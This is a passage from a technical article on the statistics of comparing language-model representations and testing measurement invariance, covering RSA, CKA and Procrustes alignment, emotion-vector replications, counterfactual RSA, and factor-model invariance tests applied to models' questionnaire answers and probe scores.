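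| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores | Result for unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with cosine distances | Order of the distances | Rotation, vector lengths, any stretching that preserves the order | 0 on average |
| Linear CKA | Dot products after centring | Rotation, a shift of all concepts, overall scale | Well above 0 with few concepts |
| Procrustes | Individual vectors after rotation | Rotation and reflection | Close to 1 with few concepts, unless tested on held-out ones |

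None of these measures depends on where the concepts lie in activation space, so a high score can't show that two item sets use the same direction for anything, or that a probe would transfer between them.

### Generalising to new concepts

A permutation test assesses whether two matrices are related for the concepts tested, but not how much the correlation would change with other concepts. This is the language-as-fixed-effect problem again. The usual standard error of a correlation doesn't solve it, because it assumes independent observations, and distances that share a concept aren't independent. With six concepts, for example, moving one changes five of the 15 distances.

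Schütt and colleagues instead resample the concepts:

1. Draw *n* concepts from the original *n* with replacement.
2. Build both dissimilarity matrices for the concepts drawn.
3. Leave out entries that pair a concept with a copy of itself. Their distance is zero in both matrices, which would raise the correlation.
4. Correlate the remaining entries.

The standard deviation over many repetitions estimates the standard error. The method breaks down with four concepts because 88 of the 256 possible draws contain at most two different concepts and so provide at most one distinct distance.

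A claim about models in general requires treating the model as a second random factor, as brain studies do with the subject. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling both factors at once counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose the choice of models contributes a variance of 1, the choice of concepts contributes 4, and noise contributes 2, so the true variance is 7. Resampling only models gives 1 + 2 = 3, resampling only concepts gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. Their correction doubles the sum of the two single-factor results and subtracts the joint result, which gives 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. They checked the correction in simulations where the true variance was known. No resampling method can make up for a sample of only three or four models.

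For a claim about a fixed list of concepts, such as six basic emotions, the researcher should keep all the emotions and resample the stories or images for each one.

### A map of emotions from stories

Research on emotion shows how these choices affect a conclusion. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the reference study, *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, in 2026. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes their procedure and repeats it on another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories covering 171 emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues then built one vector per emotion:

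1. They fed each story to the same model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. They averaged these activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.
3. They removed the principal components that explained half the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce influences unrelated to emotion.

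The first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors correlated with *valence*, or how pleasant people rate an emotion to be. The second correlated with *arousal*, or how activated it is. Human ratings were available for 45 of the emotions. Psychologists have long described emotions with the same two dimensions.

Anthropic did not release its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set to the same design. Hollowell studied the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google that had not been trained as an assistant. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), extended the analysis to three sizes of Gemma 2, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

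| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B base | Range over six Gemma 2 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | about 27% | 26.7% | 26.7–31.9% |
| Variance on second component | about 14% | 13.4% | 12.7–13.9% |
| First component with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Second component with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.36–0.67 |

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, although its correlations for Claude and the base Gemma model are nearly equal. The match appears only in the later layers and only when the components are fitted to all 171 emotions. When they are fitted to just the 45 rated emotions, arousal no longer lines up with the second component. Before layer 27 of 46, the correlation between arousal and that component changes sign several times.

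The small eigengap is a likely reason. At layer 31, where Hollowell ran the main analysis, the second component explains 13.4 per cent of the variance and the third 11.6 per cent, so a modest change in the set of emotions can mix the two. Together they predict arousal better and more steadily than the second component alone, with multiple correlations of 0.71 at layer 26 and 0.75 at layer 31, compared with correlations of −0.41 and 0.67. The data therefore better support the claim that late layers represent arousal than the claim that arousal is the second axis of the map.

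The uncertainty in these correlations depends heavily on whether stories or emotions are resampled. For the base 27B model, Hollowell's follow-up reports a standard deviation of only 0.003 in the valence correlation when stories are resampled. Resampling the 45 rated emotions in the original replication gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.54 to 0.85, or a standard error of about 0.08. Writing more stories would hardly narrow that interval. The figure of 0.81 for Claude lies inside it, so the study provides little evidence that the two models' valence correlations differ.

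Much of the geometry also comes from the words in the stories. Hollowell applied the same procedure to Gemma's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer processes them. The resulting vectors already correlated with valence at 0.48, and their pairwise similarities matched those at layer 31 with a cosine of 0.88. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18, so the layers seem to add most of the arousal structure. This baseline serves the same purpose as a text-only classifier in a probing study. A matrix built from word counts would be a stricter check for shared vocabulary, since training has already given related words similar embeddings.

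The follow-up shows why such a baseline is necessary. Hollowell fitted a linear map from one Gemma model's emotion vectors to another's, using four-fifths of the emotions, and checked whether the map took each remaining emotion to its counterpart. For every pair of models, the median held-out emotion landed closest to the correct vector out of 171. Vectors made from the token embeddings did even better, with every held-out emotion matched correctly, so success on this test doesn't require any processing by the layers.

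Hollowell also tested the map on 723 documents from outside the story collection. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell correlated the two vectors' scores across tokens and compared the result with the cosine between the vectors. Across pairs, the score correlations and cosines correlated at 0.91. But the correlation between two vectors' scores always equals their cosine when activations vary equally in every dimension. Strong agreement is therefore expected from the algebra alone, so the test provides little evidence about whether human-written text would produce the same emotion vectors.

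To find that out, researchers have to estimate new vectors from different items. All the Gemma and Claude results above use fiction written by one model.

### Changing the source and changing the architecture

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, varied the items directly. They studied six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) in three models that accept both text and images: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. The items came from seven sources: three sets of stories by different language models, two collections of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), and two sets of generated images. For each combination of model and source, they extracted a vector for each emotion, much as Sofroniew and colleagues had done.

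Xing and colleagues found a median RSA of 0.95 when they changed the model but kept the item source, and 0.66 when they changed the source but kept the model. The corresponding CKA medians were 0.99 and 0.90. By both measures, the source of the items changed the geometry more than the architecture did.

Unrelated concepts can also give high CKA values. With the variance shares that Xing and colleagues report, the formula for relabeled concepts gives an average CKA of 0.63 to 0.83, depending on the pair of sources. Their lowest value, 0.69, is therefore no higher than expected for mismatched emotions. For Qwen3-VL's vectors from AffectNet and from the Qwen3-Max stories, CKA was 0.93 against an expected 0.76 for relabeled emotions, while RSA was 0.61 against an expected 0.

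RAF-DB accounts for much of the difference between 0.95 and 0.66. Its median RSA with the other sources was 0.04, while the remaining six had a median of 0.75 with one another. In all three models, RAF-DB placed disgust near happiness and fear near anger, whereas AffectNet placed disgust near anger and fear near surprise. The images most similar to Qwen3-VL's RAF-DB disgust vector were mostly labelled happy or neutral, and only 8 per cent were labelled disgusted. Yet the six RAF-DB vectors together identified 60 per cent of the disgusted faces in a six-way choice. Disgust could therefore be read from the vectors, but its position relative to the other emotions had changed. Xing and colleagues suggest that the two collections emphasise different expressions under the same label.

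The comparison between sources and architectures is also uneven, because the models process the same images while the sources share no items. Whatever is unusual about the shared images raises the agreement between models. A fairer design would split each source in half and compare one model's geometry on the first half with another model's on the second. Comparing the two halves within one model would show the highest agreement the items allow.

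Some evidence suggests that sampling noise isn't the main explanation. When Xing and colleagues cut AffectNet from 3,000 to 377 images per emotion, close to the size of RAF-DB, the average RSA between its vectors and those from the Qwen3-Max stories stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. This makes it more likely that the sources really differ, although RAF-DB itself could still have sampling problems. The three architectures are also less varied than they sound, because InternVL3.5 is built on a language model from the Qwen3 family.

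Valence was steadier across sources than arousal. The table shows how strongly human valence ratings correlated with the first component and human arousal ratings with the second, ignoring sign and averaged over the three models.

| Source | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Stories by Qwen3-Max | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Stories by Qwen3-VL | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| AffectNet faces | 0.80 | 0.30 |
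| RAF-DB faces | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Generated portraits | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Generated scenes | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The two Qwen models wrote their stories from the same prompt, yet the arousal correlation was 0.28 for one set and 0.80 for the other. The split between high and low arousal correlations is therefore not a split between text and images. RAF-DB has the highest correlation with arousal but the least typical geometry, so agreement with one human scale is a poor summary of the whole geometry. With only six emotions, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and most of the average arousal correlations are below that.

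Selecting items can raise or lower the arousal correlation. When Xing and colleagues kept only the items whose emotion Qwen3-VL classified correctly, the arousal correlations rose from 0.25–0.30 to 0.77–0.83 for the Qwen3-Max stories and fell from 0.78–0.81 to 0.59–0.66 for the Qwen3-VL stories. In InternVL3.5, filtering AffectNet raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.63, while random subsets of the same size left it at 0.03. Filtering out unclear items can change the structure under study as well as reduce noise, so researchers should report results with and without the filter.

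Individual axes were again less stable than the overall arrangement. For Qwen3-VL on AffectNet, the first two components explained 34.0 and 29.8 per cent of the variance. The valence correlation had a standard deviation of 0.22 across the random subsets, compared with 0.05 for the RSA with stories.

### Leaving one emotion out

Xing and colleagues also used Procrustes alignment to test whether individual emotions correspond across sources. Fitting the rotation to all six emotions gave cosines of 0.89 to 0.98 between text and image vectors, but replacing the image vectors with random directions still gave 0.86. Because the model has 4,096 dimensions, a rotation can line up almost any six pairs.

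*Leave-one-emotion-out alignment* controls for this flexibility. The researchers fitted the rotation to five emotions, applied it to the sixth, and measured the cosine between the rotated vector and its counterpart. They did this for each emotion in turn and averaged the six cosines. To test the average, they shuffled the emotion labels 500 times, repeated the procedure each time, and expressed the observed average as a *z* score, the number of standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled results. They counted a *z* score above 2 as evidence of correspondence.

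Before alignment, text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 within a model. After alignment, the held-out cosines were 0.29 to 0.53 for AffectNet and the generated images, and all 27 comparisons passed the threshold. For RAF-DB, they were 0.08 to 0.21, and four of nine passed. When random directions replaced the image vectors, the held-out cosine was zero.

Five emotions can't determine a full rotation in 4,096 dimensions, so Xing and colleagues chose the rotation that changed the vectors least. Within a single model, part of any similarity before alignment can therefore carry over into the held-out result, so the held-out cosine should be compared with the cosine before alignment as well as with zero. Among the three story sets, the cosines were about 0.60 to 0.71 before alignment and 0.59 to 0.73 afterward for held-out emotions, so the rotation contributed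 almost nothing. Between AffectNet and RAF-DB in Qwen3-VL, the cosine fell from 0.65 to 0.43. The rotation fitted to the other five emotions made the sixth match worse, which is further evidence that the emotion geometry differs between the two face collections.

A held-out cosine can be low even when the two geometries are identical, so it should not be judged against a maximum of 1. The fit uses the differences among five emotions. If all six emotions were equally far apart, those differences would be perpendicular to the sixth vector and would carry no information about where it should go. This may explain a result for the Gemini stories, whose emotion vectors are the most evenly spread. Between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, the cosine was 1.00 when all six emotions were fitted but only 0.13 for held-out ones, with a *z* score of 3.3. Randomly rotating one model's own vectors and measuring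 how well the procedure recovers the held-out emotion would give a useful reference value.

The rotation is better determined when it is fitted to items unrelated to the concepts under test. Xing and colleagues gave both models 3,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and fitted the rotation to the paired activations. This raised the average cosine between the models' AffectNet emotion vectors from about 0 to 0.47. A rotation fitted to 3,000 neutral faces raised it to 0.70. Neither fit used the emotion vectors, so the alignment could not have created this correspondence from the labels.

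Adding Ministral-3's unrotated vectors to Qwen3-VL's image activations had essentially no selective effect on which emotion Qwen3-VL named. After rotation, the same vectors raised the probability of the matching emotion and lowered the others. Within Qwen3-VL, vectors from stories steered the reading of faces about as well as vectors from faces, although the cosines between the two sets were roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Vectors from different item sets can therefore have similar effects on behaviour even when the cosine between them is low.

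### What the agreement between models depends on

A high RSA between two models doesn't show which features of the items produce it. Both models could place sentences about dogs close together because they represent the meaning in the same way, or merely because the sentences share words. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) separates such explanations with *counterfactual RSA*, which changes one property of the sentences for one model only and measures how much the agreement falls.

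For each ordered pair of different sentences *i* and *j*, counterfactual RSA uses model A's distance between *i* and *j* and model B's distance between *i* and an altered version of *j*. The score is the Spearman correlation between these two sets of distances. If the alteration doesn't affect model B's activations, the score equals ordinary RSA. A score much lower than ordinary RSA means that the agreement between the models depends on something the alteration changed.

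Wu and Khosla applied this to 16 language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, using 750 sentence pairs for each type of change. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely reduced agreement. Changing the sentence structure or reversing the order of two sentences also had little effect. Changes in logical scope, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle", reduced the RSA score from 0.43 to 0.18.

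Wu and Khosla suggest that the shared geometry reflects logical meaning as well as vocabulary. However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of logic, because the logical change replaces words whereas the president–doctor swap only reorders them. They also averaged the activations over all tokens, which makes changes in word order harder to detect. The effect of the logical change was smallest in the first layer and grew towards the middle of the network, which supports their interpretation because a difference in words alone would not obviously produce this pattern. A control that replaced the same number of words without changing the logic would help to separate the explanations.

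Other changes show that RSA doesn't depend only on vocabulary. In a separate set of 750 sentences, paraphrasing changed many of the words but reduced RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order reduced it to 0.22. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched better than paraphrases, so the sensitivity to structure develops in later layers.

The agreement also depends on which distances are included. Using 10,000 sentences from the web, Wu and Khosla weighted the pairs so that RSA used only each sentence's nearest neighbours. With the nearest 0.5 per cent, agreement between models was about 0.10, compared with 0.53 for all pairs. They conclude that models share a coarse layout but differ in the details.

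The selection method probably causes part of this drop. A pair enters the calculation if it is close in either model, so any selected pair that is far apart in one model must be close in the other, which lowers the correlation. Two noisy copies of the same geometry would also show some drop, and running the method on them would show how much to expect. A different test of fine detail gave a milder result. Among 50 paraphrases of the same sentence, the average RSA between models was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 across unrelated sentences. Among sentences that shared only a grammatical form, it was 0.33.

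Agreement between models also depends on how natural the text is. When both models in a pair received the same input, natural sentences gave the highest RSA, and replacing one word with an invented one left it at about 0.48. It fell to 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words, 0.34 for grammatical sentences whose content words were all invented, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. A difference in RSA between two item sets may therefore reflect naturalness, so researchers should match the sets on it before attributing the difference to a concept. Modest correlations also warrant caution, since two models can reach an RSA of 0.31 on meaningless items, perhaps because they respond similarly to spelling and length.

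## Testing measurement invariance with factor models

When a probe does worse on a new item set, its scores may respond less strongly to the construct, contain more noise, or be shifted up or down as a whole. Transfer tests and comparisons of geometry do not distinguish between these changes. Psychologists do so with factor models, which they use to check whether a questionnaire works the same way for two groups of people. The classical test requires both groups to answer the same questions. Two item sets usually share no texts, so researchers must first decide what counts as a person, a question and a group before they can apply the test to activations.

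### The definition and the model

The standard definition comes from the psychometrician William Meredith, who published it in 1993. As Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, present it, a score *x* is invariant if

*F*(*x* | η, *g*) = *F*(*x* | η)

where η is the level of the construct, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. The groups may differ in how much of the construct they have, but members with the same level must have the same distribution of scores.

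Researchers usually can't observe η. The *common factor model* gets round this by using several *indicators*, such as questionnaire answers or probe scores, that all depend on the same η. For each indicator,

*x* = τ + λη + ε

The *intercept* τ is the expected score when η is 0. The *loading* λ is the change in the score when η rises by 1, and the *residual* ε is everything else that affects the score. In the toy example, if η is 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones, direction *d*B has a loading of 4 for both continents, but its intercept is 9 for Europe and 3 for Asia.

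A one-factor model can be tested because a shared factor η restricts how the indicators correlate. Suppose four standardised indicators have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so the first two correlate at 0.56 and the last two at 0.30. Multiplying these correlations gives 0.168, and the other two ways of splitting the four indicators into pairs give the same product. If real data depart from this equality by more than sampling error, one factor is not enough. Three indicators provide no such check, so testing a single factor on its own requires at least four indicators.

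### Four levels of invariance

Researchers test invariance in steps, each requiring more of the model to be the same in both groups. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) describes what each level of invariance permits.

| Level | What must be equal | What the researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators load on which factor | The general structure |
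| Metric | Loadings as well | Variances of the factor |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Averages of the factor |
| Strict | Residual variances as well | Averages of the raw scores |

If the residuals are normally distributed, strict invariance satisfies Meredith's definition of measurement invariance. Direction *d*B shows metric but not scalar invariance across continents. The early-layer truth probes of Poulis and colleagues fail metric invariance because negation reverses the sign of the loading.

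A failure of scalar invariance can ruin a detector without affecting its AUROC. Suppose a probe has a loading of 1 and no residual noise in two item sets, but its intercept is 0 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The researcher chose a threshold of 0.5 on the first set.

| Item set | Score when η = 0 | Score when η = 1 | AUROC | Negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
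| Intercept 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 | all |

If half the texts in each set are positive, the average scores are 0.5 and 1.1. Someone comparing these averages would wrongly conclude that the second set contains more of the construct. Pooling the sets would not reveal the problem, because both negative scores are below both positive ones, so the pooled AUROC is 1. A larger shift of 1.2 would lower it to 0.75.

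AUROC also doesn't distinguish a failure of metric invariance, where the loading changes, from a failure of strict invariance, where the residual variance changes. With residual noise of standard deviation σ, the earlier AUROC formula reduces to Φ(λ / (σ√2)). A loading of 1 and a σ of 0.5 give 0.92, and either halving the loading or doubling σ lowers this to 0.76. A factor model estimates the loading and the residual variance separately, which is useful because the two failures need different responses. A weaker loading suggests that the direction fits the new set badly, while a larger residual can arise even when the direction responds to the construct as before.

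### Reading a ladder of nested models

Each level adds equality constraints to the one before it, so the four models are *nested* and the fit can only stay the same or get worse. The statistic χ² measures the gap between the means and covariances in the data and those the model implies. Testing the increase in χ² is the obvious way to judge a step, but in large samples even a trivial difference between groups becomes significant. Many researchers therefore look at the change in the *comparative fit index*:

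CFI = 1 − (χ² − *df*) / (χ²₀ − *df*₀)

*df* is the number of degrees of freedom, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the indicators are uncorrelated. A CFI of 1 means no more misfit than chance would produce. Cipriani and colleagues use Chen's 2007 thresholds. They accept a level of invariance if CFI falls by no more than 0.010 (the ΔCFI rule) and RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom, rises by no more than 0.015.

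Cipriani and colleagues tested whether a language model could stand in for survey participants by having GPT-4o-mini answer questionnaires as British people of a stated age and gender. One questionnaire measures six factors of competence with digital technology using 25 questions. Here are the results of increasingly strict invariance tests on that questionnaire, comparing 153 simulated men with 178 simulated women.

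| Model | χ² | *df* | CFI | Change in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1114.5 | 520 | 0.954 | – |
| Metric | 1151.4 | 539 | 0.953 | −0.001 |
| Scalar | 1424.0 | 558 | 0.932 | −0.021 |
| Strict | 1455.3 | 583 | 0.931 | −0.001 |

The metric model has 19 more degrees of freedom because it equates 25 loadings, six of which only set the units of the factors. It passes easily. The scalar model fails because CFI falls by twice the permitted amount. The strict model changes the fit only slightly, but it also fails because it keeps the equal intercepts rejected at the scalar step. The results therefore support comparing how much simulated men and women vary on each factor, but not comparing their averages.

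Cipriani and colleagues nevertheless treat their hypothesis as supported, and they claim "full" invariance across gender in their abstract. The χ² values imply that RMSEA rose by about 0.014 at the scalar step, just within its limit, but their rule requires both conditions to be met. They did report a failure for another questionnaire, about noticing climate change, where CFI fell to 0.640 at the same step.

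The increase in χ² that corresponds to a 0.010 drop in CFI depends on the sample size and on how strongly the indicators correlate, because both affect the denominator of the CFI formula. In the ladder above, the denominator is about 12,900, so a drop of 0.010 corresponds to about 130 points of χ² beyond the added degrees of freedom. The scalar step added about 250. Probe scores may correlate far more strongly than questionnaire answers, so a researcher who applies the 0.010 threshold to them should first simulate scores with a known shift in the intercepts and check that the threshold detects it.

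When a step fails, researchers often free the few indicators responsible and keep the rest equal, which they call partial invariance.

### Three ways to carry the test over

The table shows three ways to fit language models into this framework. Only one has a body of published results. It treats models or personas (described characters that a model plays) as respondents to a single questionnaire, and the results concern their answers rather than probe scores. The arrangements for probe scores are extrapolations from the classical method.

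| Respondents | Indicators | Groups | Sample available | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models or personas | Answers to the same items | People and models, or two wrappers | Tens of models, or any number of personas | Published studies of answers |
| Texts | Scores from several probes | Item sets | Hundreds of texts from fewer families | Extrapolation |
| Models or personas | Scores on two different item sets | None, since every respondent takes both | Tens of models, or any number of personas | Alternate forms of human tests, extrapolated to probes |

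Sample size limits all three. Cipriani and colleagues cite a guideline of ten respondents per question, or at least about 300 in total, for exploratory factor analysis, which looks for factors without specifying them in advance. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, which is a large number for this field but still too few for many factor methods. They used factor analysis only where the models with complete answers outnumbered the questions, and used principal components otherwise. Four of their 135 analyses had fewer than five complete sets of answers.

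Even thousands of models might not form a proper sample. Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the about 4,500 models on a public leaderboard were versions of a few pretrained ones. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat one model as an individual or as a population of possible respondents.

Having one model play 300 personas provides enough respondents for a factor analysis, but the results describe how that model portrays differences between people. Adding personas provides no information about other models. Some personas can also be identical. For the technology questionnaire, Cipriani and colleagues specified only age and gender, so many of the 331 simulated people must have shared a description. Any difference between the answers of two people with the same description came from randomness in the model's output.

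### Invariance tests on models' answers

Factor models need variation between respondents. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave the BFI-2, a 60-item personality questionnaire, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Without personas, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, which left nothing to analyse. The researchers then created variation by assigning 100 personas or by fixing the first answer, and collected 100 completed questionnaires for each setting.

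In people, the BFI-2 separates five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and open-mindedness. None of the language models reproduced this pattern. When the variation in answers came from personas, the five-factor model had a CFI of at most 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2, far below the usual standard of 0.95. Sühr and colleagues therefore did not run the sequence of invariance tests, since adding equality constraints would only have worsened the fit. They concluded that the questionnaire is not invariant between people and these models.

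Low CFI values alone would be weak support for that conclusion, because human answers to a similar questionnaire reached only 0.71. When each trait is split into three narrower parts, CFI rises to 0.90 for people but is no higher than 0.55 for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree gives an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit to the human data, but this factor model could not be estimated from any of the language models' answers.

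The tendency to agree also threatens scalar invariance. Sühr and colleagues measured it on a different 50-item questionnaire, where some items describe a trait ("I am extraverted") and others its opposite. They reversed the scores on the opposite items, so both kinds should have the same average. In a sample of about a million people, the difference between the two averages was close to zero. On the five-point scale, it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Agreeing with everything raises the intercepts of the items that describe the trait and lowers those of the reversed items, so the apparent level of extraversion depends on the mix of items.

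These answers also show that a high reliability coefficient can't replace a test of fit. Cronbach's alpha, which rises when items correlate more strongly, was 0.94 for Llama 2 in one setting, higher than the human value of 0.87. Yet a model with one factor per trait fitted those answers very poorly, with an average CFI of 0.49.

In their later paper, Sühr and colleagues report that the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squared, these loadings mean that the trait explained 36 per cent of the variance in people's answers to the item and about 6 per cent in GPT-4's. All 100 runs came from one model without personas, and 18 of the 60 items were dropped because the answers never varied. The comparison therefore shows that random variation in GPT-4's answers has a different structure from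 differences between people. It doesn't show how the item would behave across many models.

The level of invariance reached varies across questionnaires and prompts. When Cipriani and colleagues compared real people with simulated ones on the technology questionnaire, the configural model fitted well (CFI 0.953), but CFI fell by 0.016 at the metric step and 0.031 at the scalar step. For the climate questionnaire, even the configural model did not meet their standard for fit. They report scalar invariance for two new questionnaires that they built from simulated answers and then gave to real people. Selecting items that suit the simulation may have contributed to this result.

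Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave language models much more information about each person. Their *digital twins* are models that receive someone's earlier survey responses and predict that person's answers to other questions. Zhang and Ma tested invariance with networks instead of factor models. Items are the nodes, clusters of connected items replace factors, and a network loading measures how much an item contributes to its cluster.

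On one personality inventory, the twins often reproduced the five expected clusters, and Gemma-4-31B-it did so however much personal information it received. But no comparison with people reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. Richer information made the predictions more accurate but did not make the loadings equal. On a second inventory, fewer than half of the items had different loadings, though the human answers did not form five clean clusters. A model can therefore predict people's scores fairly well even when the items relate to one another differently in its answers than in people's answers.

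Zhang and Ma also compared each model with itself when given different amounts of personal information. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to using wrappers as groups. The five clusters generally held, except for gpt-oss-120b on the first inventory. On the second inventory, loadings differed mainly when a prompt contained little relevant information, such as demographic details alone. However, changing the personal information also changes the character the model is asked to play, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrapper.

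Translation is a cleaner case. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey while playing real Lithuanian employees, then repeated part of the study in English with the same 30 profiles. Answers in the two languages correlated at 0.889, but the average answer to an item moved by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points when they repeated the survey in Lithuanian. Since the profiles didn't change, the most natural explanation is that translation shifted the intercepts. Confirming this would require a factor model, and 30 profiles are too few to fit one to 68 items.

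Human factor structures may fail in models partly because a few broad response habits dominate the answers. Plisiecki and colleagues summarised each of 45 questionnaires in one score per model and found that a single component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in these scores, although the questionnaires covered traits as different as empathy, need for certainty and mindfulness. The component partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers were. The study was exploratory and had no matching human sample, so it can't establish that the structure differs from the human one. But it suggests that two models' scores on an empathy questionnaire may differ for reasons unrelated to empathy.

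### Why Tucker's congruence needs a null

When a full ladder is impossible, researchers sometimes compare only the loadings. *Tucker's congruence* between loadings λ in one group and μ in another is

φ = Σλᵢμᵢ / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine between two lists of factor loadings. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.85 as fair similarity and values above 0.95 as practical equality.

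The formula for φ doesn't subtract the average loading, so φ can be high just because all the loadings are positive. Suppose four items load at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one group and at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the other. The strongest item in one group is the weakest in the other, yet φ is 1.64 / 1.74, or 0.94. Averaged over every possible order of the second list, φ would be 0.97, so the observed value is lower than the chance average.

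With several factors, the researcher also has to match each factor in one group to one in the other, and choosing the best match raises φ further. To account for both problems, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels of each model's loadings 500 times and recalculated φ each time. The table compares the models' loadings with those of 263 employees.

| Questionnaire | Mean φ | Mean φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
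|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |

The engagement questionnaire has the highest φ, but ten models did no better on it than shuffled labels. One of the ten had a φ of 0.856, enough to pass the rule of thumb. The performance questionnaire has a lower φ but much stronger evidence of a matching structure, although seven models are missing from that row because their factor solutions failed.

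Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance level for engagement to its 17 items and three factors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors. A more likely cause is that the engagement items all measure much the same thing, since similar items tend to have similar loadings. In the human data, Cronbach's alpha is 0.93 for the whole engagement questionnaire and 0.72 for the whole performance questionnaire.

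Beating the shuffled labels shows that the loadings correspond to some extent, but not that they are equal, which metric invariance requires. φ also contains no information about intercepts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried the ΔCFI rule but dropped it because their factor models did not converge reliably with so few respondents.

### Texts as respondents

All of these tests concern models' answers, so they don't settle whether a probe is invariant. A model could represent a persona's extraversion consistently and still agree with too many statements when it answers. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023), a study of image networks, notes that methods for testing measurement invariance rely on statistical models such as factor analysis and can't be applied directly to neural networks.

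Quiroga and colleagues measure whether an activation stays the same when the input changes, for example when someone rotates an image. This is a different property from measurement invariance, although both are called invariance. A wrapper could move every activation a long way at right angles to a probe's direction without changing the probe's scores. Conversely, an activation that stayed the same when someone negated a statement would be useless for detecting truth.

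Probe scores, however, are ordinary numbers, so a factor model can use them as indicators. Each text then counts as a respondent, each probe as a question, and each item set as a group. In the truth design, the researcher could train one probe on each of the four topics, apply all four to new texts, and compare plain statements with question–answer items. The probes need different training items. Probes from neighbouring layers read almost the same activations, so they would share errors, which the factor model could attribute to the construct.

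This requires more texts than the truth design provides. Holding out three families per topic leaves 12 test families, with 48 items in each format. At four items per family, reaching 300 items per format would require 75 held-out families.

The more serious problem is that the invariance tests detect disagreement between indicators, not a bias they share. Suppose moving to a new item set raises the scores of all four probes by 0.6, and all four have a loading of 1. A factor model with equal intercepts fits these data perfectly, with the mean of η estimated as 0.6 higher in the new set. The set would pass the scalar test even though all four probes would flag the same innocent texts. Such a shift is plausible because probes trained in similar ways may all respond to the same nuisance feature.

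Known labels solve this problem. If every text has a reliable label, the researcher can put it in place of η and estimate a regression for each probe:

score = τ + *a* × set + λ × label + *b* × set × label + error

The coefficient *a* is the difference in intercepts and *b* is the difference in loadings. For direction *d*B on Set A, with Asia coded as 0 and Europe as 1, the values are τ = 3, *a* = 6, λ = 4 and *b* = 0. For a probe whose scores reverse under negation, *b* would be about −2λ. The error should include a family effect, as in the earlier model for item sets. A non-significant *a* or *b* doesn't prove that the sets are equal, and showing that requires an equivalence test.

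For a labelled construct such as the truth of simple statements, this regression is easier to run than the ladder and catches more. The factor model is more useful when nobody knows the construct's level for each text, as with how strongly a model suspects it is being evaluated. Even then, a small subset of texts with trustworthy labels would help reveal a bias that all the probes share.

### Two item sets as alternate forms

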